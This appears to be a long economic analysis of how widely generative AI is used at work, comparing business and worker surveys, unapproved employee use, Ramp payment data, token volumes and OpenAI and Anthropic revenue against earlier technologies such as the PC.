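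The BTOS figure is almost certainly too low as a measure of where people use AI at work. The share of workers whose workplace has at least one generative AI user must be at least as high as the share who use it for their own jobs, which was 41% in the RPS. In the BTOS, the employment-weighted share of firms whose workers use AI was also 41%. Both figures could be right only if everyone at those firms used generative AI and nobody at other workplaces did. The surveys don't match exactly, since the RPS includes government workers and the self-employed and doesn't limit when the use took place. But even the 35% of workers who had used generative AI in the previous week would require six in seven people at the adopting firms to use it, with no users elsewhere. Businesses that answer the BTOS probably miss much of their employees' AI use, including some that nobody approved.

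The BTOS remains the best guide to what businesses recognise as their own use of AI. The SBU is better treated as an upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools at work, as Allen suggests.

Firms' use of AI is difficult to compare with their use of earlier technologies. The CPS asked individuals about computers, so it cannot show how many firms had one, and good comparable figures for websites and cloud services are also lacking. For AI itself, *AI Adoption in America*, by Kristina McElheran and her co-authors, uses a 2018 government survey of 850,000 US firms that asked about five technologies, including machine learning and automated guided vehicles. Fewer than 6% of firms used any of the five, or just over 18% weighted by employment. By the winter of 2025–26, the BTOS figures were 18% of firms and 32% weighted by employment. The survey questions differ too much to calculate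 an exact growth rate, but firms were clearly using AI before ChatGPT, so November 2022 is the wrong starting date for their adoption of it.

### Small effects so far, bigger ones forecast

In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives about their own use. Of those who answered, 28% did not use AI in a typical working week, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours, and 7% for longer. The economists assigned a number of hours to each answer and got an average of 1.5 hours a week. American employees who answered the same question averaged 1.8 hours, close to the two hours or so implied by the RPS. The executives who decide whether a firm adopts AI therefore seem to use it about as little as other workers.

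British executives' average AI use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year. The share who used no AI fell from 45% to 25% over the same period, so the average among users rose only from about 1.6 to 1.9 hours. As in the RPS, most of the growth came from new users.

More than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, defined as sales per employee. Since 69% of firms used AI and only 11% reported any effect on productivity, at least five in six adopters reported none. Tabarrok reports that in the BTOS supplement, 95.7% of answers indicated no effect on employment in the previous six months, with the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

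To calculate averages from the answers, Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. On this measure, AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over three years, and its average effect on employment was almost exactly zero. These averages could miss small gains, because sales per employee vary for many reasons and an executive would struggle to notice an improvement of half a percent. If every firm that reported no effect had actually gained 0.5%, the average would be about 0.7%. That would still be a small gain, given that most of the firms said they used AI.

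The executives expected more from the next three years:

| Expected change over three years | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Executives, US | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| Executives, UK | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| Employees, US | +0.9% | +0.5% |

On average, executives forecast a productivity gain almost five times the one they reported for the previous three years. Their average employment forecast amounts to about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. British firms that expected to shrink said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people, which would make it harder to see than layoffs. But about six in ten executives expected AI to have no effect on productivity by 2029, and a similar share expected none on employment.

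These forecasts deserve some weight because the executives have predicted their own sales and staffing a year ahead fairly accurately, but they have no such record of predicting the effects of a new technology over three years. Their forecast of 1.4% is less than half a percent a year, which would be welcome in countries with weak productivity growth but far from transformative. It fits the slow-diffusion claim quite well, though a three-year forecast cannot test a claim about decades.

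### What McKinsey's respondents can show

McKinsey's 89% is the weakest evidence about firms in general. Its online survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, of whom 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Such companies are a tiny fraction of all firms. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which prevents a country with many respondents from dominating but does not correct for company size. The survey also counts respondents rather than companies, so two people from the same company would count twice. The 89% is best read as the share of respondents, mostly senior staff and many at very large companies, who say AI is in regular use somewhere in their organisation.

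In McKinsey's survey, only 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as the year before. About 6% belonged to organisations that McKinsey calls high performers, which attribute at least 5% of these earnings to AI and describe its impact as significant. The survey overrepresents larger companies, which are further along with AI, so the share of all firms with any effect on earnings is probably well below 37%. By contrast, 80% of respondents who used AI at work said it had improved their own productivity. They may overestimate their gains, but it is also plausible that time saved by individuals does not raise a company's earnings until managers give them other work.

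The survey also gives reason for caution about executives' forecasts about jobs. In 2025, 32% of McKinsey's respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026, 14% said it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered in both years, so a change in respondents does not explain it. The share who expect a reduction in the next year has nevertheless risen to 39%.

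The best evidence of deeper change is in how firms describe their workflows. Nearly three-quarters of the high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. Overall, that is about 28% of the organisations that used AI. Only about 200 of the roughly 1,500 respondents at these organisations worked in technology, so even if all of them had reported a redesign, about one in six of the rest would have done so too. That is more reorganisation than the slow-diffusion claim might suggest for 2026, at least among companies like these. But respondents decided for themselves what "fundamentally" meant, and they could have said yes if only one department had redesigned its workflow.

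## Employees who use AI without their employer's approval

When businesses answer surveys about AI, they leave out some use that employees started on their own. An accountant can open a free chatbot on a phone, paste in a paragraph and copy the answer into an email, without a purchase order or help from the IT department. The result is ordinary text, so colleagues can't easily tell that a chatbot wrote it.

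Unapproved use was rarer with earlier technologies, which cost more and were harder to hide. An office computer in the early 1980s took up half a desk, and business software usually needed a licence and someone to install it. Around 1980 some managers did bring in Apple II computers to run VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet, before their companies had any policy on personal computers. But a computer cost more than a month's pay for a clerk, so few clerks would have bought one for work.

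An employer can provide an AI tool, tolerate one that employees found for themselves, or not know that they use one. A company that buys ChatGPT licences provides the tool. A shop owner who knows that the bookkeeper uses the free version, and doesn't mind, tolerates it. A bank that blocks chatbots on its network may not know that its analysts use them on their phones. Unsanctioned use includes the analysts' use and often the bookkeeper's, since many employers tolerate tools they have never approved. Managers who don't know about a chatbot can't change a deadline or a procedure because of it, as the shop owner can.

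### Who pays for the tools

In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 373 employed Americans about who provided the AI they used for work. All had used AI in the past week, at least as much for work as for personal purposes. A third used a service that their employer paid for or provided, 50% used only their own subscription or no subscription, and 11% used both kinds. The respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, but the sample was small, so the 50% could be off by about five points either way. That share may also be too low for workers in general, because Ipsos didn't ask people who used AI mostly for personal purposes and only occasionally for work.

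Most of that half probably pay nothing. In the poll, 31% of all adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, but only 4% paid for it themselves.

In the same poll, 76% of people with an employer's subscription used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own and 38% of those on free versions, according to Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026). Epoch AI leaves open whether a subscription leads people to use AI for more of their job or the heaviest users are the ones who ask for a subscription.

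Using one's own tool isn't the same as hiding it. PYMNTS's *Employers Encourage AI at Work, With or Without Guardrails* reports that about 70% of workers who use AI for their jobs say their workplace encourages it, and fewer than one in ten say their employer actively discourages it. If these workers resemble the ones Ipsos surveyed, the two groups must overlap:

own tools only + encouraged by employer − 100% = 50% + 70% − 100% = 20%

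At least 20% of people who use AI for work would then have an employer who encourages it but doesn't provide the tools. That is two-fifths of those who use only their own tools. In an Ipsos poll commissioned by Google, 37% of workers said their organisation gave guidance on AI, but only 27% said it provided AI tools.

In October 2024, half of employees told the Pew Research Center that their employer neither encouraged nor discouraged using chatbots at work. Bans seem to stop few people. Among workers who had never used a chatbot for their job, 9% gave their employer's ban as a major reason, while 36% said their job had no use for one.

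### Employers still influence use

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that AI use was much higher among workers whose employers encouraged it, which suggests that adoption depends partly on what employers want. They surveyed about 21,000 workers in the United States and six European countries in January and February 2026, and asked whether their employer rewarded performance, promoted people for it and acted when someone did poor work. Workers who rated their employer one standard deviation higher on these practices were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use generative AI. Their employers were also more likely to encourage AI use and provide tools. Encouragement and tools both strongly predicted whether a worker used AI, but training did not.

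The economists don't claim that encouragement causes use. A manager may start to encourage AI after noticing that half the team already uses it, and ambitious people may choose employers who reward results. But Bick and colleagues had earlier concluded from their American surveys that a firm's climate and policies play an important role in adoption. Employees can start using a free chatbot without their employer, but many seem to wait for a signal from their employer first.

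### Surveys of people who hide their use

Unsanctioned use was easier to explain in the first two years after ChatGPT's release, because many firms offered no approved AI tools. The Irish Times' *Bosses struggle to police workers’ use of AI* (2024) described early adoption as happening "in the shadows". By September 2024, fewer than half of the executives surveyed by the law firm Littler said their organisation had rules on generative AI. Many employers with a policy had started with a blanket ban.

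Microsoft's *Work Trend Index* from the same year, produced with LinkedIn, reported that 78% of AI users brought their own AI tools to work, a figure that has been widely repeated. The survey covered 31,000 people in 31 countries, mostly office workers. Microsoft sells AI tools that employers can provide instead, so it had an interest in the result, and the survey was done before many companies bought AI licences. In the March 2026 Ipsos poll, 61% of people who used AI at work relied at least partly on their own tools, but the two samples are too different to show a trend.

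Later surveys give very different figures for secret use. TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* reports that nearly a third of AI users hide it from their employer. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) says half of workers use unapproved tools every month. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using tools their company has banned. That is hard to reconcile with the small share of workers whose employers discourage AI, although a company can encourage AI in general and ban particular products. Many of these figures come from companies that sell workplace technology, which can sell more of it if hidden AI use looks like a large problem.

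The Decoder cites a Slack survey in which nearly half of office workers said they would not tell their managers that they used AI, for fear of seeming lazy or incompetent or of losing their jobs. Some employees prefer their own chatbot even when the company provides a good one, because the company's version may record how much they use it. People who hide their AI use at work might also lie about it in surveys, so some of these figures could be too low.

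The best-known claim of a "shadow AI economy" comes from a 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA. *The GenAI Divide* reported that only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs. It drew on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. These were not random samples of companies or workers, and people who go to such conferences are probably more interested in AI than most managers.

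Other writers often misquote the figure as 90% of employees. The difference is enormous, because one person with a chatbot is enough to count a whole company. Suppose only 10% of workers use their own AI tools, spread evenly across firms. The chance that a firm with 30 employees has at least one such worker is:

1 − 0.9^30 = 96%

Even if using a personal chatbot for work were fairly uncommon, almost every sizeable company would have someone who did it. The NANDA report is reasonable evidence that unapproved use occurs in most large organisations, but it can't show how many people do it.

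### How much of the survey gap this explains

In late 2025, about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only about 10% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Hidden use is an appealing explanation for the 31-point difference. Yet the Bureau's own data can close it without any hidden users:

| Measure, winter 2025–26 or shortly before | Result | Increase |
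|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI to produce goods or services | 10% | |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% | 8 points |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | 14 points |
| Firms whose workers use AI in their tasks, weighted by employment | 41% | 9 points |

Changing the question twice adds 17 percentage points and weighting adds 14, though the split would differ somewhat if the steps came in another order. European data also suggest that wording matters a lot. Bick and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap* that the share of European firms using AI for any purpose was five times the share using it for production. When firms could choose from a list of eight technologies, the share of workers who used AI was on average only 4 points above the share of firms that did.

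Not everyone at a firm with AI uses it, so firms could be missing some of their employees' use despite the match at 41%. If 60% of the workers at the firms in the last row had used generative AI in the previous week, they would make up 25% of all workers (0.41 × 0.60). But 35% of all workers had used it, so the other 10% would work for firms that didn't report any use. This remainder is about 8% if the rate is two-thirds and about 15% if it is half. These rates are guesses, but *Mind the Gap* found that 53% of Americans at workplaces with more than 250 employees used generative AI. The calculation also assumes that private-sector employees, the only ones the Census Bureau's survey covers, use AI about as much as other workers.

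Firms' survey answers may therefore leave out between a fifth and two-fifths of the people who use AI in a given week. Only some of these people are hiding their use. An owner who knows that staff use ChatGPT for emails may not count this as the business using AI, and the person who fills in the form at a large company may never have asked whether employees use it. Some secret use also doesn't affect the gap between the surveys. For example, an analyst may secretly use a chatbot at a bank that already reports using AI. Hidden use is probably common, but question wording and weighting explain more of that gap.

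Surveys of executives can also overstate firms' AI use. Bick and colleagues point out that Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about their personal AI use before asking about their firm's. Executives who had just thought about their own use of a chatbot may have counted it as the company's.

### Doctors and lawyers

Critics of the slow-diffusion claim, such as the AI Futures Project, argue that cautious institutions can't slow the spread of AI if their members use it without approval. They cite doctors and lawyers because both professions have strict rules and mistakes in them can have serious consequences.

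Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk professions. They expect most doctors to distinguish these tasks from treatment decisions, and say malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage the rest from leaving those decisions to a chatbot. They also defend asking a chatbot for a second opinion, since even an unreliable system can catch errors.

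Their evidence was the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, in which 66% of nearly 1,200 doctors used AI, according to Henry (2025), in *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI*. The association's next report shows that this figure was too generous. AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) splits it into 48% who used AI in their practice and 18% who weren't sure which AI uses their practice offered. The 2026 headline of 81% likewise includes 9% who were unsure, which leaves 72% who used it. The 1,342 doctors who answered this question in early 2026 reported these uses, among others:

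| Use in the doctor's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Doctors still use AI much more for paperwork and summaries than for diagnosis, as Narayanan and Kapoor said, but their point that diagnostic use had grown by only one percentage point in a year is out of date. The fastest-growing use, summarizing medical papers, is hard to classify. More than a third of doctors now use AI this way, and a summary could be mundane reading done out of curiosity or part of a clinical decision, such as when a doctor checks the standard of care just before prescribing a drug.

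The AMA survey is weaker evidence on whether doctors use AI without their institution's approval, because these figures don't show who approved the tools. But 71% of doctors were concerned about patient privacy when they used AI that their institution hadn't provided, compared with 42% for AI that it had. FOX 13 News' *Americans using AI to diagnose health issues, study finds* describes a survey of 2,206 clinicians in 109 countries. Most relied on general chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than medical software, which supports the critics, but fewer than one in five used AI for clinical decisions, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Given both surveys, the critics' figure of 76% of doctors using ChatGPT for such decisions looks unrepresentative, unless it counts anyone who has ever tried it.

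There is less evidence on lawyers. A third of the lawyers, accountants and compliance staff in a Thomson Reuters survey used unapproved AI, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Adoption Often Slow + Chaotic, TR Survey Finds* (2026). The figure was 41% among those who thought their organisation was moving too slowly on AI. Thomson Reuters sells software to these professions, and its figures don't separate polishing an email from looking for precedents. Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot made up, so some clearly risk using AI for serious work, but court cases can't show how many.

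The critics are right that professional rules don't stop doctors and lawyers from using AI, though most of the use so far is in routine tasks, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. Routine use can still matter, since doctors spend much of their day on documentation. But it is unclear from either argument whether hospitals and law firms have changed how they work.

### Why secret use can leave a firm unchanged

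Suppose an analyst has three days to write a report, finishes it in one with a chatbot, and hands it in on the third day to avoid questions. The manager still allows three days for the next report, charges the client for three and employs the same number of analysts. If the analyst rests for the two days saved, the firm produces no more than before. If the analyst uses them to write another report, output rises, but the manager doesn't know why and can't arrange for anyone else to do the same.

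Secrecy also limits what the AI can do. An employee can paste text into a chatbot, but an agent that processes invoices needs access to the accounting system, which only the employer can properly give. Colleagues can't learn a method from someone who is hiding it. The changes that Narayanan and Kapoor call diffusion, such as new procedures and a new division of work, require managers to know about the tool.

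Fortune (2026) reports that 78% of executives want to discipline employees for unapproved AI use, which gives employees another reason to hide it. But employers also face pressure to provide AI tools. Artificial Lawyer reports that a quarter of the professionals in the Thomson Reuters survey want to leave their jobs within two years because their firm doesn't provide them. Some firms will buy a tool once they find out how many of their staff already use one, in which case unapproved use would have led to earlier official adoption. None of these surveys follows the same firms over time, so they can't show how often that happens.

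## Payments, token volumes and AI company revenue

Payment records and server logs, unlike surveys, don't depend on what people remember, admit or count as AI. But payment records leave out free use, and counts of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, include a lot of text that no person asked for or read.

### The Ramp AI Index

Ramp, a US company that provides businesses with corporate cards and bill payment, publishes the best-known payments data. Its AI Index is the share of businesses in its records that made any payment for AI in a given month. By autumn 2026 it covered more than 85,000 US businesses. According to TechInformed, Ramp counts subscriptions to language models and coding agents, tokens that developers buy, and rented AI computing as AI spending. One employee's $20 subscription is enough for a firm to count as an adopter.

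Ramp's index of business AI adoption rose from 6.6% in 2023 to 50.4% in March 2026, according to its *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026). Growth stopped at least twice. The share slipped from 42.5% to 42% between May and June 2025, and Holmes, in *Why Some Companies Are Canceling ChatGPT Subscriptions*, suggested that companies were looking for the cheapest option. It was 44.8% that October, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and barely changed in November, at 45%. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* attributed the second pause to the fading effect of that year's better models. Growth resumed after both pauses, so a flat month or two is little evidence of where adoption will level off.

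The index reached 56.8% in October 2026, about one percentage point higher than in September, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). It rose by about 1.3 points a month in the year to March 2026 and by 0.9 points a month over the next seven months. These rates are approximate because Ramp changed its method in 2026 to recognise more AI suppliers.

In mid-2025, with the index near 40%, Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to Ramp's data that reached about 80% of businesses by 2028. If that curve levels off at 100%, it should have passed through roughly 60 to 64% in October 2026, a few points above the actual figure. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* nevertheless described the share of businesses using AI as "rapidly approaching 100%". At October's pace of one point a month, paid adoption would take more than three and a half years to reach 100%.

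Ramp's customers are also not typical businesses. In March 2026, 80% of its venture-backed customers paid for AI, compared with 64% of those owned by private equity firms and 45% of the rest, according to Appalach AI's *Business AI adoption crossed 50%*. Investor backing explains only a small part of the gap between Ramp's figure and the Census Bureau's. Leaving out every investor-backed firm would lower Ramp's March figure only from 50% to 45%, while the Census Bureau's survey put AI use at 18.9% of firms. Firms that choose Ramp over an ordinary bank card may be keener on software, whoever owns them. The Census Bureau's respondents also seem to overlook some use, so the true share of firms that pay for AI probably lies between the Bureau's figure and Ramp's.

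The index can understate adoption too, because it misses free tools, AI features within other software and anything a firm buys without Ramp, as FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) and Benaich point out. A payment also doesn't prove that anyone uses the product.

### Sixteen dollars per employee

Ramp now reports how much firms spend on AI as well as whether they spend anything. In October 2026, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month. Firms in the top tenth spent $801, and those in the top hundredth spent $10,200, more than 600 times the median. The typical adopter pays less per employee than the $20 price of a basic subscription.

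Kharazian argues that AI spending is failing to spread beyond a small group of technology, finance and technical services companies, most of them with venture capital. One percent of businesses account for 80% of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. The dollar amounts support this argument, but Kharazian calls the median firm's growth "sluggish", which understates it. The median firm's spending rose by $0.93, or 6%, in October, and would double in a year if it kept growing at that monthly rate. Even then, the median firm would need about five and a half years to spend what the top tenth spends now.

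The figures for the top 1% are volatile because the group is small. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported a fall of nearly 10% in August 2026, after late transactions had raised July's figure from about $7,400 to $8,000. Engineers' summer holidays may have caused part of the fall.

Many firms pay more than one supplier. In October, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Since only 56.8% paid for any AI, at least 28.6% must have paid both:

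44.8% + 40.6% − 56.8% = 28.6%

That is half of all paying firms. Some may be comparing products before settling on one, while others use different models for different jobs.

### What a token count measures

AI companies also publish how many tokens their systems process. Google's monthly total went from 9.7 trillion in April 2024 to 480 trillion a year later, and to about 1,300 trillion by October 2025. Microsoft said it processed 50 trillion in March 2025. OpenAI said in October 2025 that developers were sending 6 billion tokens a minute through its programming interface. That is about 260 trillion a month, not counting ChatGPT.

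These totals are too large to measure people's activity. If all of Google's tokens in October 2025 had gone to the world's 6 billion internet users, each would have received over 200,000, or about 160,000 words. Few people read that much in a month. Google's total includes both the input and output of its models, as well as the AI summaries that appear above search results without anyone asking for them. The companies count different products, so their totals can't be added up or ranked.

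Token volume is the product of three quantities:

tokens = users × requests per user × tokens per request

Suppose a company's staff use a chatbot for a year and then switch to a model that reasons at length before it answers:

| | First year | Second year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 times |
| Requests per user per day | 5 | 10 | 2 times |
| Tokens per request | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |
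| Tokens per day | 5 million | 200 million | 40 times |

Token volume has grown fortyfold, while the number of people has doubled. If the price falls from $10 to $2 per million tokens, the daily bill rises eightfold, from $50 to $400. AI use would then have grown by a factor of 2, 8 or 40, depending on whether one counts people, dollars or tokens.

Tokens per request have grown for reasons that have little to do with demand. Reasoning models write long intermediate steps, most of which the user never sees. Agents use even more tokens because they call the model again after each step and resend much of what it has already read. An agent that takes 50 steps and processes 20,000 tokens at each one uses a million tokens on a single instruction. In September 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours to search biological data. That is as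 many as 210,000 chatbot exchanges of 1,000 tokens each. At the list prices of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 model, the search would have cost between $2,100 and $10,500, depending on how much of the text the agents read rather than wrote.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of tokens per user shows how hard it is to separate these causes afterwards. Sam Altman said in October 2024 that OpenAI's token volume had grown fiftyfold since the previous November. The number of ChatGPT users had grown 2.5- to 3-fold, so volume per user could have grown up to twentyfold (50 / 2.5). Epoch AI notes that Altman didn't say whether the figure covered input, output or both, and that longer answers could explain some of the growth. The total also included tokens from other companies' software that runs on OpenAI's models, so a developer who had a program summarise a million documents would have raised the average even if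 ChatGPT users had changed nothing.

In 2026, falling prices widened the gap between token volume and spending. Ramp's customers paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and $0.68 by about September, a fall of 41%. They would have had to buy 69% more tokens to spend the same amount. Kharazian then found that the price had dropped another 21% in a month, while spending on tokens rose by 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic, which implies that volume grew by nearly 30%. The average price fell partly because of price cuts and partly because firms moved routine work to cheaper models. For this reason, Sacra repeats a warning from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, that token volume doesn't translate directly into requests, users or spending.

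### Tokens on Sundays

The timing of token use gives some indication of whether people or programs are responsible for it. If agents worked around the clock, each day of the week would account for about 14.3% of tokens. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that Sunday's share of tokens among Ramp's business customers fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions.

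Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The data are better evidence that employees start the work than that they supervise it, because an engineer who gives an agent four hours of work on Tuesday morning and goes to a meeting produces the same weekly pattern as one who watches every step. Customer service chatbots may also follow the working week because customers do. Although Sunday's share fell, its volume rose if the weekly total grew by more than 56% over the period. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with a large part of business use already running without anyone at work.

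### How many users pay

Most people who use ChatGPT do not pay for it. Epoch AI collected press reports of 6 million paying users out of 110 million in January 2024, 16 million out of 350 million in December 2024, and 20 million out of 500 million in April 2025. The paying share fell from 5.5% to 4.6% to 4% because the number of free users grew faster than the number of subscribers.

That decline has since reversed. Faisal reported that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying subscribers and had about 1.2 billion weekly users, which implies that 8.3% of weekly users pay. From April 2025, subscribers grew fivefold, while users grew by a factor of 2.4. Some of the increase in subscribers probably came from ChatGPT Go, a cheaper subscription that OpenAI has introduced, so the average subscriber may pay less than before. The increase is still a sign of deeper use, since these people could have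 stayed on the free version.

Payments also understate the value that free users get. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to people minus what they pay for it. If about half of US adults are users, this comes to roughly $1,300 per user each year. Such estimates are uncertain because few people have had to decide what a free chatbot is worth to them. But even if the estimate were several times too high, nearly all of this value would not be counted in revenue.

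### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

AI companies usually quote annualised revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Company executives gave the figures for 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI's for 2025, as round numbers. Anthropic's later figures come from Sacra and from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, and OpenAI's latest from Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

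| Date | OpenAI, annualised | Anthropic, annualised |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | over $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Late May 2026 | | $47 billion |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion | |
| End of October 2026 | | $80 billion |

Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, gives the last figure as $81 billion.

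Annualised revenue is a poor guide to what a fast-growing company has earned. Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, less than half the annualised figure for October. Annualised figures can also vary with how revenue is defined. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in late September that OpenAI's recurring revenue was close to $70 billion a year, but the company told investors in November that it had ended September at roughly $50 billion. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes part of the difference to accounting.

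Quarterly revenue is more reliable. OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the same quarter, up from $1.38 billion a year before. Anthropic's lead is partly due to accounting, because it includes sales made through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $30, the model's maker could report either $100 or $70 in revenue, depending on the method.

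Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Price reductions took about $600 million off third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so lower prices account for little of the slowdown. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

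### A few thousand large customers

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue from customers who pay by usage, mostly developers and companies, and 21% from subscriptions. OpenAI has more consumers, but Blake reports that businesses provided over half of its revenue in the third quarter.

About 11,900 customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 each over twelve months. Together they provided 74% of its revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. Roughly 40 million smaller customers provided the rest, about $230 each. The five largest customers accounted for around a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Some large customers build Claude into software they sell, so the people who use Claude are more numerous and varied than Anthropic's direct customers.

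Existing customers seem to have driven most of the growth. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, a measure that compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier:

net revenue retention = current revenue from last year's customers / their revenue a year earlier

Last year's customers therefore now pay about nine times as much as they did then. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was 12.3 times its level a year earlier, which suggests that nearly three-quarters of it came from these customers (9 / 12.3). This estimate is rough because the two figures may cover slightly different periods and customers.

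Workers who use generative AI reported using it for about as many hours each in spring 2026 as in late 2024, while Anthropic's existing customers multiplied their spending. Both can be true if the extra money pays for agents, which use many tokens for each minute of a person's attention, and if it comes from too few firms to have much effect on a national survey.

### The PC at the same age

A fair comparison with earlier technologies has to adjust for inflation and the size of the economy. The table compares the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic with three earlier markets at about the same age. All conversions are approximate.

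| Market | Years since launch | Annual revenue | In 2026 dollars | Share of US GDP at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's personal computers, 1984 | 3 | $4 billion | $13 billion | 0.10% |
| US internet advertising, 1999 | 4 | $4.6 billion | $9 billion | 0.05% |
| Google, 2004 (from its first search adverts) | 4 | $3.2 billion | $6 billion | 0.03% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2025 | 3 | $29 billion | $30 billion | 0.09% |
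| OpenAI and Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | almost 4 | $108 billion | $108 billion | 0.34% |

The last row is based on quarterly revenue multiplied by four and an assumed US GDP of about $32 trillion. The comparison with GDP only gives a sense of scale, because much of the revenue comes from abroad and GDP counts value added rather than sales.

After three years, the two AI companies earned about as much relative to the economy as IBM alone had earned from the PC. The whole PC industry was ahead, because Apple sold $1.5 billion of computers in 1984 and Commodore, Tandy and others added more. Generative AI did not pass that level until 2026. To match 0.34% of GDP in 1985, PC makers would have needed sales of about $15 billion, nearly three times what IBM and Apple together had sold the year before. The AI total leaves out Google, Microsoft and every smaller supplier.

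Revenue supports a stronger claim about how fast generative AI has spread than user counts do, but for a shorter period. Hundreds of millions of people tried it for free in the first two years, when it earned little. In 2026, businesses began spending on it faster than they had on the PC or the early internet.

### Does the money refute slow diffusion?

Epoch AI cites the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue as evidence that adoption extends beyond ChatGPT's popularity. The argument is persuasive because a company that increases its spending ninefold in a year has presumably found something worth buying. Paying customers also adopt new capabilities quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models through OpenRouter moved to the latest model within two months. Over 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to Azhar's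 *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (2026). But changing the model behind existing software may take one line of code, whereas the slow stage Narayanan and Kapoor describe is the reorganisation that comes before the software exists.

Some of this spending may be experimental. Companies often try a technology before they know whether it is worth the money, and the median firm's $16 per employee could easily be a trial. That explanation is less convincing for customers who have increased their spending ninefold, especially now that some firms limit the use of expensive models to save money. Still, most customers could cut back quickly if AI disappointed them, because few have made long commitments. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about two months' worth at October's rate.

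Another reply is that investors subsidise the prices. OpenAI's adjusted operating margin was −109% in the third quarter, so it spent $2.09 for every dollar it took in. With the same costs and customers, it would have to charge about twice as much to break even. But those costs include research on future models and service for around a billion people who pay nothing, so the loss doesn't show that OpenAI sells tokens to businesses for less than they cost to produce. Anthropic had an adjusted margin of 15%, which excludes the cost of employees' shares and charitable donations. Investors' funding of AI customers may matter more, because many of the heaviest spenders are start-ups that pay their AI bills with venture capital. If investors stopped funding them, these start-ups would have to cut their spending whether or not the tools were useful.

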